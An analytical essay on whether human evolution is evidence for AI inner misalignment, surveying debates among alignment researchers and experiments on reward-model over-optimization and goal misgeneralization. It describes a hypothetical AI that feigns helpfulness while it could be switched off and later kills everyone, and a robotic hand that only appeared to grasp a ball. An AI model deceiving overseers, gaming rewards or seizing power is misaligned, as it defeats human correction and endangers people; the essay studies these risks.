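Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, also criticizes the evolution analogy in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. He distinguishes an outer algorithm from the inner algorithm it edits. When engineers train an AI system to play Pac-Man, the outer algorithm is a learning rule and the inner one plays the game. In human evolution, the outer algorithm is natural selection and the inner one is the brain, but the brain itself learns. Byrnes expects people to write the learning algorithm for advanced AI themselves, as they have written all the well-known ones, rather than find it through an evolution-like search. A commenter objected that he had ignored the case for replacing human design with automated search.

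In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), Byrnes proposes replacing the analogy with a story about a designer called Ev, who gives humans their taste receptors and inborn drives. Ev stands for the programmers, and a human lifetime stands for AI training. As *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* summarizes the story, she then goes away for 100,000 years. Her design works well in the world she knows, but she doesn't foresee that people will fill the world with ice cream and cola, or that a drive to explore their surroundings will lead them to explore video games indoors.

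Byrnes therefore agrees with Pope about which process resembles AI training, but ice cream remains a problem under that analogy. Ev rewarded sensible things in the situations she had in mind. Byrnes emphasizes that humans then changed their own environment by accumulating knowledge, until they had options that no forager had, such as hormonal birth control. A designer can't easily test a reward in situations that the learners haven't invented yet.

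He finds reasons for both reassurance and concern in the story, and ends up mostly pessimistic. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* treats Ev's absence as the crucial feature, because a learner without close supervision can develop in unexpected ways. Pope's optimism relies on developers being present where Ev was absent. We can't learn from human history how well they could supervise a system that understood more than they did, because that is an engineering question.

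### Fitness, reward and wants

Separating two possible mismatches clarifies much of this dispute. Reward circuits can fail to match fitness, and what a person wants can fail to match the reward circuits. In Byrnes's picture of the brain, as Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes it, the reward circuits correspond to a mostly hardwired "steering subsystem" that supplies goals and reward signals. What a person wants corresponds, in this picture, to a "learning subsystem" that learns from experience under the steering subsystem's guidance.

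When someone loves ice cream and eats too much of it, their wants match their reward circuits very well. The mismatch is between reward and fitness. Pope accepts this mismatch, and even calls the gap between human values and inclusive genetic fitness "near-total", but he denies that it is evidence of how an AI system's goals will relate to its own training.

A child who licks a frozen pole wants to do something unrewarding, but the pain quickly removes that desire. If people always learned this way, they would want whatever rewarded them, apart from a few mistakes that experience soon corrected.

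Addictive drugs show that people don't always pursue reward. Cocaine acts directly on the brain's reward system by preventing neurons from reabsorbing dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward. Most people know that cocaine can be intensely rewarding, yet many who could get it refuse it. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing its task over completing the task without reward. In his example, a reward optimizer would rather have the reward for eating pizza than the pizza. Someone who turns down cocaine to stay a good parent makes the opposite choice.

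The behavior of people who have never tried the drug is easier to explain. In shard theory, a reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to it, so the drug's reward hasn't strengthened any of theirs. They also know that addiction would harm things they already care about, and can avoid it for the same reason they avoid other injuries.

Former users are more informative, because the drug has rewarded them many times. Some people recovering from opioid addiction take naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors. A monthly injection makes heroin largely unrewarding for several weeks. These people are deliberately removing a reward their brains would otherwise deliver, which would make no sense if reward were what they wanted.

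One could still argue that they want the most reward over a whole lifetime, and that addiction brings misery in the end. Pope removes this complication with a thought experiment about a button that would give you the greatest possible reward but kill a member of your family. He expects that most people wouldn't press it, and concludes that humans are misaligned with their own reward circuits. His prediction is untested, and people may refuse partly because the thought of pressing the button is unpleasant. But someone who only wanted reward would put up with a moment's horror to get the greater reward that followed.

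Many people with an addiction want to quit but keep using, so repeated reward can control what a person does without changing what they would choose on reflection. When people do resist, the mismatch between what they want and what rewards them may even help their fitness by protecting them from a reward that no longer has much to do with survival or having children.

Pope's objection therefore replaces one example of misalignment with another. A person who acquires values from ordinary life, then encounters a drug and refuses it, is a single learner in a new situation, as the comparison with AI requires. But this person has departed from reward, not directly from fitness. Pope finds this kind of departure fairly reassuring, because people's values still resemble what they have found rewarding. For example, someone who grew up loving dogs would probably not get rid of all dogs if they became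 very powerful.

### Exaggerated foods

In his replies to critics, Pope says that human life contains no "test" environment, because people receive rewards for as long as they live. But every situation has a first time, and a reward that someone has yet to receive cannot explain what they do before receiving it. We can therefore roughly gauge how much behavior his objection applies to by looking at what people do in first encounters.

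Reinforcement during a person's lifetime can explain much of the human taste for rich food. An adult who craves a particular brand of ice cream has usually eaten it many times, and reinforcement would produce that craving. The mice that gave up a calorie-free sweetener within two days show how quickly an animal can revise its tastes when the consequences change.

A baby's pleasure at a first taste of something sweet is different, because babies like sweetness from birth. The gull chicks are an even clearer case, because they pecked at a striped red rod though they had never seen a parent. New training cannot explain these inborn responses. Selection built them into the animal, although, like the beetles' response to bottles, they may not involve a goal.

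### Contraception

Reinforcement alone explains contraception less well. A woman who starts taking the pill does so because she knows what it does and wants the result, not because taking it was rewarding before. People also decide whether to have a first child before they have any experience of being a parent. Pope himself separates behaviour that training directly rewards from behaviour that arises in any other way, such as by combining things the learner picked up separately. Planned contraception belongs mostly in the second group.

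The objection still applies to the aims behind the plan. Although a woman's method is new to her, she may want two children and a career because she grew up in the modern world among people who had both. A forager with the same genes might have wanted something else.

The arrival of the pill comes closer to moving a single learner into a new environment. The United States approved it as a contraceptive in 1960, and many of the women who soon began taking it had grown up without it, so their surroundings changed after they had formed many of their values. But couples had been limiting their families by other means for generations, so these women probably already had the aim that the pill served. This fits Pope's claim that one learner changes less in new conditions than two learners with different upbringings differ from each other.

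Migration would allow a better test. Adults who move from a country with large families to one with small families are like the forager who moves to the city, while children born to them after the move are trained anew. If Pope is right, the children should go on to have families closer in size to the local norm than their parents did. Researchers would have to allow for income and for any differences between people who choose to migrate and those who stay.

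### Ends learned from culture

Fresh training seems to explain the most when people learn their goals from their culture. Someone who devotes her life to mathematics or a religious order had to learn that it existed, usually from people who admired it. Pope describes culture as a way for each generation to supply better training data to the next. No forager had such data, so the difference between a forager's ambitions and a mathematician's is very weak evidence of what would happen to either person's ambitions in a new environment.

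Fitness still has some influence on which cultures survive to pass on their values. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* notes that past monastic movements limited their own size. Mowshowitz thinks fitness kept culture in check better when culture changed slowly, and that far more people now belong to cultures that are very bad at reproducing themselves. If he is right, the weakening of that check is a change in how whole populations acquire their values, which can happen without any individual abandoning a goal.

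Some people change their goals as adults, and reward explains this less easily. Someone who stops eating shrimp out of concern for the animals gives up a food that used to reward her. She is applying a concern she already had to a case her earlier experience never covered, so Pope's objection doesn't rule her out as an example of a single learner in new conditions.

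## Which of the three, if any, shows inner misalignment?

A human departure from fitness counts as inner misalignment only if selection worked by a definite standard and the person has a goal that differs from it. The person must also pursue that goal competently in new circumstances, and the departure must not be explained by error or fresh training. The first two requirements could fail whatever example we choose. If selection never had a single standard, there was nothing for anyone's goals to match, and if some people do pursue genetic fitness, their goals match the standard.

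### Does anyone pursue fitness itself?

Soares wrote a 2022 essay because people kept disputing his claim that humans don't maximize their genetic fitness. He thought they were confusing two claims. The first, which he hoped was uncontroversial, is that people don't literally aim at fitness and regularly give some of it up for other things. The second, which he considers more debatable, is that the future would not be particularly good if an AI system valued goodness only in the way that people value genetic fitness.

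He supports the modest claim with offers that someone who cared only about fitness should accept. In the first, a stranger offers to replace your enjoyment of scenery and art with a mechanism that serves the same function better, such as getting you to settle in safe places with plenty of food. If you worry that potential partners would find you dull, the stranger makes you just attractive enough in other ways to cancel the loss. He also asks whether you would feel that almost everything of value had gone if your children moved from their bodies to computers and left their genomes behind. In the last offer, you die, and something else uses your atoms to spread your genes as effectively as those atoms can, which a fitness maximizer would consider close to the best offer anyone could make.

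One commenter objected that a person who secretly maximized fitness would refuse too, because saying yes makes a bad impression. Since people are imperfect liars, the person might even believe the refusal. If so, answers to imaginary offers can't settle the question. What people do with real opportunities is harder to dismiss. Few men donate sperm, although sperm banks pay donors. Another commenter found that the banks accept only 1–10% of applicants, which weakens this evidence a little.

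Other readers defended parents with small families, who may have two children because they doubt they could prepare four for adult life. Someone replied that richer countries tend to have lower birth rates, so the best strategy for fitness might be to raise many poor children with few options. Parents who cared about fitness itself would find this plan tempting, and revulsion would be a strange reaction.

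A different objection is based on the world's population of eight billion, but a large population doesn't show that humans are doing well by evolution's standard. Natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, and growth of the whole species doesn't change their relative frequency. Nor does having many descendants show that people want to spread their genes, since descendants can be a by-product of wanting other things.

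In an essay now titled *Deprecated*, Shoshannah Tekofsky argued that some people do aim at fitness. She described people who choose partners who are healthy and likely to be good parents, and who give up careers that would leave no room for a family. She also thought Soares's offers were unfair, because people would sensibly refuse brain surgery they didn't understand. She replaced the surgery with pills, one of which makes healthy food delicious and unhealthy food taste horrible. Then she imagined a genie who has found you the perfect partner, but one who will die if exposed to fine art. She expected most single people to accept, and concluded that people don't care that much about art.

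These offers are more attractive than Soares's, but only because they include things that people want for reasons other than fitness. One commenter would take the pill to lose weight and live longer, and hadn't thought about having more children. Someone who gives up art for the perfect partner may just want the partner. Soares's last offer provides only fitness, and Tekofsky herself turned it down.

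Other readers eventually changed Tekofsky's mind. One example they discussed was fertility doctors who secretly used their own sperm to treat patients, and who seem as close to fitness maximizers as anyone. One commenter pointed out that none of the doctors he had read about appeared to have spent any money on having more offspring, although they could have paid for a dozen surrogate pregnancies. Tekofsky had also written that during her first pregnancy her own needs began to feel secondary to those of her bloodline. A commenter replied that someone who cared about inclusive fitness would already have felt this way about her cousins and their children, only less strongly. A feeling that begins in pregnancy looks more like an inherited mechanism for maternal care than a concern for inclusive fitness.

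Tekofsky withdrew the essay, explaining that she had meant "optimizer" in its everyday sense. In that sense, a student who studies every waking hour except one evening a week with a partner is still optimizing for grades. Inner misalignment, however, only requires that the person's goal differ from the standard. Parents who organize their lives around their children, but would not make them miserable to get more grandchildren, have a goal that is close to fitness but not the same. So even the people Tekofsky had in mind meet this condition, and most others clearly do.

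### Was fitness ever the standard?

Sotala denies that selection had a single standard. He thinks it favours particular traits, and that these keep changing. Peppered moths in England were mostly light until factories blackened the cities. Dark moths were then harder for birds to see and became more common, until the pollution fell and light ones took over again. Some bacteria go through a longer cycle. A strain that makes a toxin and its antidote can kill its competitors, but once only immune bacteria remain, those that save energy by not making the toxin do better. Once the toxin is gone, making the antidote wastes energy too, and when the antidote has disappeared, the toxin is useful again.

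Sotala argues that fitness only measures how strongly selection favours a trait. He imagines breeding moths for a light colour that depends on one gene with a light and a dark variant. Of his 100 moths, he breeds all 36 that have two light variants, 36 of the 48 that have one of each, and 8 of the 16 that have two dark variants. Each moth he breeds contributes 100 copies of the gene to the next generation.

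| Variant | Copies at the start | Copies passed on | Fitness (copies passed on per original copy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 120 | 5,400 | 45 |
| Dark | 80 | 2,600 | 32.5 |

The breeder wanted light moths. It would be odd to say he wanted fit ones, because the fitness figures just reflect his preference. They would be the same if birds had eaten the moths that didn't breed. Sotala concludes that it is equally misleading to say natural selection optimizes for fitness.

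Some scholarship supports this reading. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) compares four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and argues that each can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection, so the basic theory of evolution can do without the word "fitness". *The natures of selection* (2010) finds that the philosopher Elliott Sober, who treats selection as a force, sometimes equates that force with variation in fitness and sometimes with selection for particular properties. Sotala and his critics disagree about much the same choice.

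Gao accepts that calling fitness "the objective" is sloppy, but he thinks there is an important difference between the breeder and the birds. The breeder's choice of a colour makes that colour fit. In the wild, a colour spreads because it helps moths survive and reproduce. To predict which colour would spread in an unfamiliar forest, a biologist would have to find out which moths survived better there. Knowing which colours selection had favoured elsewhere would be little help.

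Gao compares evolution to the training of AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. A tactic that wins early in training may stop winning when the program's opponents learn to counter it, but the program is still rewarded for winning. Sotala replies that the bacteria are more like a program that is rewarded first for winning and then for losing. Gao seems to be right, because the bacteria that leave the most descendants spread at every stage of the cycle. Giving up the toxin is therefore like dropping a tactic that no longer wins.

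Selection can also reduce a population's average fitness. Sotala gives the example of a bush that evolves a trunk and shades its neighbours, which weaken and die. Trunks spread until every plant has one, and then every plant spends energy on wood and produces less fruit than the bushes did. This rules out average fitness as the outer objective, but not relative fitness. An outer objective only has to be a quantity by which selection favours some individuals over others, and at each step the taller plants left more offspring than their neighbours.

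It is less clear exactly what this quantity counts. A commenter on Soares's essay noted that the history of selection fits "spread your genes" and "spread the information that makes you what you are" equally well, because our ancestors had no way to separate the two. Children who moved to computers would no longer spread our genes, but they might still spread that information. The maze agent with its red doors raises the same problem. Another commenter wanted to count ideas as well as genes, and by that measure a childless teacher might do very well. But genes built the basic drives of the human brain, so they are the natural thing to count when we ask what selection led people to want.

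Soares agrees that evolution cannot want anything. This does not reassure him, because a powerful AI system might regard human wishes as equally incoherent and ignore them.

### Exaggerated cues

Someone who cannot resist a superstimulus may be making a mistake, responding to a badly specified reward or pursuing a goal. Mistakes may explain the behavior of the gull chicks and the jewel beetles, but people usually know what they are eating or looking at.

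Whether the reward is misspecified depends on which process we call training. If training is what happens during a person's life, as Pope argues, a love of ice cream results from a misspecified reward. If evolution is the training process, the brain's reward circuits are part of the trained system, and their response to sugar and fat is one of its proxies for genetic fitness.

The best candidate for having a goal separate from fitness is a man who prefers pornography to looking for a partner, knows what he is giving up and is content with his choice. He pursues this goal effectively, setting time aside for it and looking for new material when he gets bored, and he isn't confused about anything. Earlier rewards have shaped his tastes, but they can't explain his response to the first pornographic picture he saw.

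Unlike this man, many people who respond strongly to superstimuli want to stop. Someone who plans every morning to quit and fails every night has a goal that the superstimulus keeps him from achieving. His failure is poor evidence that he competently pursues the wrong goal.

Even for the contented man, the exaggeration of the cue matters less than his attitude to it. He would be just as good an example if the pictures were no more exciting than a real person, as long as he knowingly preferred them. Superstimuli are therefore good evidence that people respond to proxies but weak evidence of inner misalignment.

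### A missing outcome that people arrange

Suppose the birth rate has halved in two towns, in one because a pollutant has made many people infertile without their knowledge, and in the other because couples use contraception. Both towns have lost the same number of births, but only the second town's loss reflects what people want. The infertile couples would be glad to get rid of the pollutant, whereas the couples using contraception would be upset if it failed. Penguins that look for fish in empty water are like the people in the polluted town.

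Couples who use contraception know that sex can lead to children, so we can rule out error. They also show competence by preventing pregnancy, and they could use the same knowledge to have more children.

The evidence on family size shows that most people who use contraception want some children, but fewer than they could have. This makes the departure from fitness clearer, because a couple who want two children have considered how many to have and chosen fewer than they could raise, while a couple who cared only about sex might never think about descendants.

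Sotala would reply that people have always weighed children against other things, and that they are still doing what selection favoured. A small example shows how he and Gao can both be right. Suppose a couple's first child is worth 12 units to them, the second 6, the third 4 and the fourth 3, so the kth child is worth 12/k. They keep having children as long as the next one is worth more to them than what they would give up to have it.

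| Environment | Cost of each child | Children the couple has | Children that would be best for fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, with relatives nearby to help | 2.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Modern city | 5 | 2 | 6 |

Suppose that in the old environment a fifth child would have endangered the other four, so stopping at four was also best for fitness. In the city, the couple could safely raise six. They value children just as they did before, so Sotala can say that nothing has broken, while Gao can say that the couple's goal used to coincide with fitness and no longer does. That is goal misgeneralization, the same failure as in the agent that learned to look for red things while every door was red.

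The real case is less clear, because upbringing also affects how many children people want, as Pope's objection implies. But upbringing explains that number better than it explains why people could learn to want so few. If selection had given humans an unlearned craving for grandchildren as strong as hunger, people who grew up among small families would probably still feel it. People seem to have inherited a desire for children that they are willing to trade against other desires.

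Contraception is therefore the best of the familiar examples. It clearly meets the conditions about goals and competence if small families do leave fewer descendants, as the Swedish records suggest. Fresh training explains part of the behavior, but probably not all of it.

### Ends that nobody had before

A human goal unrelated to any drive that selection favoured might seem to be the strongest evidence of inner misalignment, because even a complete list of those drives would not have been enough to predict it.

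Yet new ends fit the definition of inner misalignment less well than old ones do. The usual worry is about a goal that produced good behaviour in training and produces something else later, and a goal that didn't exist during training can't have produced any behaviour then. Gao makes this point with an imaginary AI system that wants to make tiny metal squiggles. The worry is that it wanted squiggles from the beginning and pleased people because they could have switched it off. Once they can't, it makes squiggles and kills everyone in pursuit of the same goal.

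New goals also often fail the condition about fresh training, because people learn most of their unusual ambitions from others. Someone who gives up eating shrimp after reflecting on animal pain avoids this problem, but she may only have extended her existing sympathy for other creatures to shrimp.

The argument from evolution requires new goals only if the standard is something other than genetic fitness. If the standard is fitness, old desires that no longer lead to descendants are enough.

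### Fitness or favoured traits

If the standard is the particular traits that selection favoured, as Sotala suggests, most of the examples stop being failures.

| Example | Judged by inclusive genetic fitness | Judged by the traits that selection favoured |
|---|---|---|
| A man who contentedly prefers pornography to finding a partner | Misaligned, though he learned some of his tastes | Mostly aligned, because selection favoured sexual interest |
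| A couple who use contraception and want two children | Misaligned, though their upbringing influenced the number | Mostly aligned, because people have always weighed children against other aims |
| Parents who adopt an unrelated child by choice | Misaligned | Aligned, because selection favoured caring for children |
| Someone who pursues a truly new end | Misaligned, unless fresh training explains it | Misaligned, unless fresh training explains it |

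Only the new goal counts as a departure by both standards, which helps explain why Sotala thought his opponents needed an example of a drive that had appeared from nowhere. They do need one by his standard, but Gao judges by survival and reproduction, so a change in what the old drives lead to is enough.

The standard based on traits is too easy to meet, because we can pick the traits afterwards and describe them so that whatever people do now still fits. Gao's squiggle-maker would also meet it, since training did favour pleasing people while they held the switch. The standard of fitness is so hard to meet, as Pope pointed out, that we learn little from humans falling short of it.

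A fairer standard would describe each trait together with the effect that led selection to favour it. By this standard, an ambitious parent who spends everything on one child's education and ends up with no grandchildren has departed from what selection favoured, even though the ambition is ancient. Contraception is still a departure. Enjoying a sunset is not obviously one, since it need not leave people with fewer descendants.

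### Weak and strong versions of the argument

Sotala accepts a weak version of the argument from evolution, that evolved behaviour can outlast its benefits to fitness, but rejects a strong version, that humans have departed from fitness completely. If the weak version is right, we have no particular reason to expect an AI system trained to pursue a goal in one context to pursue it in a very different one. If the strong version is right, we should expect the system's behaviour to depart from its training until it is practically unrecognizable.

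Contraception supports the weak version, but it gives much less support to the strong one, because people who limit their families mostly still want children and look after them well. Anyone who defends the strong version has to show how far goals will diverge, and one species during one period of falling birth rates provides little evidence of that.

Gao replied that the weak version is the whole argument and is enough to make a sharp break likely, because abstract drives can lead to completely different actions in new circumstances. But his own example, the smallpox campaign, shows that a large change in behaviour can be welcome.

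Sotala adds that the human case may make the danger seem greater than it is. Selection gave people many competing desires, so it isn't surprising that they sometimes put other things before children, whereas developers could train a system on one explicit goal from the start. Gao doesn't think this matters, because a system trained for a single goal can still end up with several abstract drives that happen to serve it. He suspects that even AlphaGo had a collection of drives for different situations in Go rather than a general desire to win, though neither he nor Sotala could check this by looking inside the program.

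Soares's more ambitious claim from 2022 also concerns how large the gap becomes. He argues that two goals that coincide in ordinary circumstances tend to diverge when someone pursues one of them to an extreme. Parents would go on loving children who had given up their genomes, so with enough technology, parents' love for their children might do nothing to pass on their genes. Similarly, a system that cared about something close to human values might create a future with little value in it.

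A commenter thought Soares's reasoning proved too much. It implies that you should be alarmed if an exact copy of you, who also values coffee enough to spend $40 a month on it, became extremely powerful, which seems absurd. The example does show that a small difference in values need not grow into a large one. But the copy still cares about everything else you care about. The parents' love is different because it never included concern for genes and only happened to benefit them.

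### What reviewers made of the analogy

In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on X, the philosopher William MacAskill considers evolution a fine analogy for explaining to a layperson that you don't automatically get what you trained for in new conditions. He thinks it is a bad guide to how difficult alignment will be, because evolution wasn't trying to produce creatures that would maximize fitness in unfamiliar environments, while AI developers will be trying to do the equivalent. They can watch a system in a wide range of situations, including ones chosen to expose its faults. They can also shape each system in finer detail, partly inspect its internal workings and train it not to seek power.

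These differences matter for contraception because nobody tested how foragers would use the pill and adjusted their desires before it became widely available. Modern couples are no less misaligned with fitness as a result, but they are weaker evidence about a training process that includes such checks. How much weaker depends on whether developers can identify the equivalent of the pill before a system finds it.

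One defender of the book complained that MacAskill compared evolution with the whole process of developing an AI system, whereas the book used evolution to illustrate a single training run. A critic replied that very few readers would interpret the book so narrowly.

Rob Bensinger's *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* likewise denies that the main case rests on evolution. Bensinger says the evolution analogy illustrates one point, that the link between a training target and the final goals of a much smarter mind is "complex and contingent by default". He then restates the argument without the analogy.

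1. Training for success tends to produce minds with many internal drives, which balance out to give success in training.
2. Current AI systems show many signs of such drives.
3. When developers fix a problem, they seem to hide the drives that caused it rather than remove them.

Human evolution could at most be an example of the first step, and only research on AI can support the other two. MacAskill replied in the comments that Bensinger's points don't show that an AI takeover is overwhelmingly likely.

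The alignment researcher Paul Christiano prefers the analogy of animal breeding, because people can deliberately shape AI training. He thinks humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely have both qualities across the current range of human behaviour. Like Sotala with his moths, Christiano's breeder selects directly for the wanted trait. A commenter on another post objected that breeding leaves out the most important part of the human story, the move from having few options to having a great many. Farm animals never make that move, so a breeder doesn't find out what they would do with more power.

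Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, share Pope's view that AI training resembles human learning more than it resembles evolution, and they conclude that "you do get what you train for". They emphasize that gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, adjusts all of a network's internal numbers, and that what people learn is fairly predictable. For example, someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending money at interest will almost certainly condemn it too.

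The example shows that upbringing predicts what people will disapprove of, which is easier than predicting what they will do when they can make money. Some medieval merchants living under religious bans on usury devised contracts that earned interest under another name. Adjusting every number in a network is also not the same as choosing its goals. A commenter on Soares's essay observed that gradient descent has no separate compartment of values to work on and keeps whatever small changes improve the results. Barnett and colleagues are right that gradient descent controls a network more finely than selection controls a brain, but we can't tell from this alone which of two goals a network has learned if both earn the same score.

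In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) concedes more to Yudkowsky and Soares. He finds it quite plausible that AI systems will have strange motives, but he notes, as Pope does, that they learn the relevant concepts, such as helpfulness and honesty, during training.

Carlsmith mainly disputes the step from strange motives to catastrophe. He accepts that a system with slightly wrong long-term goals could ruin the future by pursuing them extremely hard, which is close to Soares's more ambitious claim. But he thinks developers should aim for systems that follow instructions and refuse opportunities to go rogue, and that such systems can be safe without having exactly the right values. He compares them to image classifiers, which sometimes fail on pictures that would not fool a person but are still reliable enough to use. Contraception is little help in judging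 this proposal, because selection never favoured people for following a designer's instructions. Carlsmith still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strangely motivated systems that are smarter than humans to turn down chances to take power, and he wants any period of such reliance to be short.

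## Do trained AI systems show the same three patterns?

Engineers choose an AI system's training objective and can repeat the training with one thing changed, which nobody can do with human evolution. AI training and evolution are different kinds of process, as Pope objects, but experiments on AI systems can still show whether exaggerated cues, decoupled cues and new goals are separate failures, and whether the same remedies work on all of them.

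### Exaggerated cues and learned rewards

Developers have no formula for a good chatbot answer, so they ask people which of two answers is better and train a second network, called a reward model, to predict their choices. They then adjust the chatbot until the reward model gives its answers high scores. Because the reward model only approximates people's judgement, answers can eventually get worse as their scores rise, which researchers call over-optimization.

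Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how it happens in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. (Gao also defended the argument from evolution against Sotala.) Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They had it label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models on those labels.

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes n answers to a question and the reward model picks one. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the selected answers differ overall from those the chatbot would ordinarily give. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The true reward, meaning the gold model's score, followed the formula

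R(d) = d(α − βd)

It rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen only for illustration, the formula gives these values.

| Answers to choose from (n) | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

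Gao and his colleagues settled on the formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. When they trained the chatbot by reinforcement learning instead of picking among its answers, the true reward followed a similar curve, with β log d in place of βd.

Their explanation for the fall is close to the account of the bird on the giant egg. Suppose the longer answer was better in every comparison the reward model learned from. The model may learn that longer is always better, because no example contradicts this, and so give its highest scores to answers far longer than anyone wants. Random noise alone would not cause a fall. If each score were the true quality plus normally distributed noise that varied as much as the quality did, a one-point rise in score would bring half a point of quality on average, so quality would rise more slowly than the score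 but would not drop.

In this comparison, the reward model is the bird and the chatbot's answers are the egg. Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the chatbot's weights, so it cannot give the chatbot a new goal, yet the answers get worse. The curve is therefore evidence of reward misspecification, just as Pope's critics said ice cream was. A chatbot trained by reinforcement learning might come to pursue length for its own sake, but the same curve could appear whether or not it did.

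### Newer results on over-optimization

Over-optimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a chatbot directly on the comparisons, and found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods. Correcting for response length did not fix the over-optimization and may have made it worse.

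*Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal-reasoning model on an imperfect reward. After training, the model's answers contained more citations, more legal jargon and 86 more words on average. Its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points, as 141 answers went from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. This looks like a superstimulus that exaggerates the features that make writing seem lawyerly. But the paper's subtitle calls the failure "strategic abstention", so the change in style may not have caused the loss of accuracy.

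True reward doesn't always rise before it falls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same constant to every true score. This makes every score wrong but leaves the ranking correct, so choosing the top answer never does harm. The paper also cites Khalaf and colleagues, who found that quality can improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then recover, depending on the conditions. The result depends on whether the errors favour the answers that optimization selects. Similarly, a bird's preference for exaggerated eggs does no harm until someone gives the bird such an egg.

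Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far developers can push a chatbot when they have only M comparisons. In their simplified model, the average gain in true reward cannot exceed roughly

σ√(2 min{K, log(pM)})

Here σ is the spread in the quality of answers, K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given question. Allowing K to grow faster than log(pM) brings no further gain and risks over-optimization. More data helps slowly. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), raising M from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases the gain by about 40%.

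Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold judge and clearly ruled out growth in proportion to M or √M. With the smallest reward model, however, √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation and log M for 99.0%, so the two fit almost equally well. The evidence for √(log M) was stronger with larger reward models.

Several remedies partly work. Gao and his colleagues got better results from larger reward models and from more comparisons, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Penalizing the chatbot for moving away from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping the training early. Developers can also collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model during training. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and his colleagues calculated that dividing the training into k rounds adds βd log k to the final reward,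 so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimization but with diminishing gains.

A developer can correct a reward model that overrates long answers before the next round of training, while inborn human reward circuits change only over many generations. But the developer has to notice the error first, and the experiments with gold models leave out mistakes by human judges. Gao and his colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to place itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball.

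### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known AI counterpart to a decoupled cue comes from the video game CoinRun, in which an agent starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

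In CoinRun, the end of the level is the cue and the reward from the coin is the outcome. The test moved the coin but left the cue unchanged, so putting the coin back would make the same behaviour successful again. The agents had also stopped learning before the test. So unlike a person who grows up among supermarkets, a CoinRun agent is one trained system in a new environment, and new training cannot explain its behaviour.

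An agent running to the end of a level often bumps into the coin on the way, so getting the coin doesn't show that the agent was aiming for it. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, and its trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the difference may just reflect the trained agent's greater skill at staying alive.

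Langosco and his colleagues also proposed a way to tell whether an agent is pursuing a goal or merely following a routine, which the jewel beetle example did not settle. They calculate the probability of the agent's path, τ, in two ways. The first assumes that the agent is pursuing some reward R and averages over possible rewards. The second assumes that the agent is a "device" d that follows a fixed rule and averages over possible rules.

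p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

The η terms are prior probabilities, or how likely each reward or rule seemed beforehand. If the agent earns little reward in the new environment and p_agt is larger than p_dev on average, its behaviour counts as goal misgeneralization. The result depends on the priors chosen. Langosco and his colleagues computed both sums only for a simple grid world.

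The CoinRun agent has to plan around obstacles, which suggests that it has a goal. Error is harder to rule out. Langosco and his colleagues allow that an agent might not recognize a coin in an unfamiliar place, in which case it would be more like a penguin looking for fish where there are none.

In another of their games, a maze, the target during training was a yellow diagonal line, and the test offered a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the yellow gem 89% of the time. The training target was always both yellow and a line, so this choice is a mistake only if the designer wanted lines.

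In the other game, the agent collected keys and used them to open chests, but only opening chests earned a reward. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. Like Allport's miser, it put too much effort into acquiring a means that was no longer scarce.

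### Moving the coin during training

Varying the training levels largely fixed the CoinRun failure. When Langosco and his colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it much more reliably, and more variation helped further. Shah and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that an agent trained with coins scattered over only the rightmost 20% of each level later collected coins anywhere in the level.

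A little variation does not always stop an agent from relying on location. In another maze, the agent's target, a piece of cheese, was always in the upper right corner during training. Langosco and his colleagues gradually enlarged the area where the cheese could appear, but the agent kept using location as a guide until the area was quite large.

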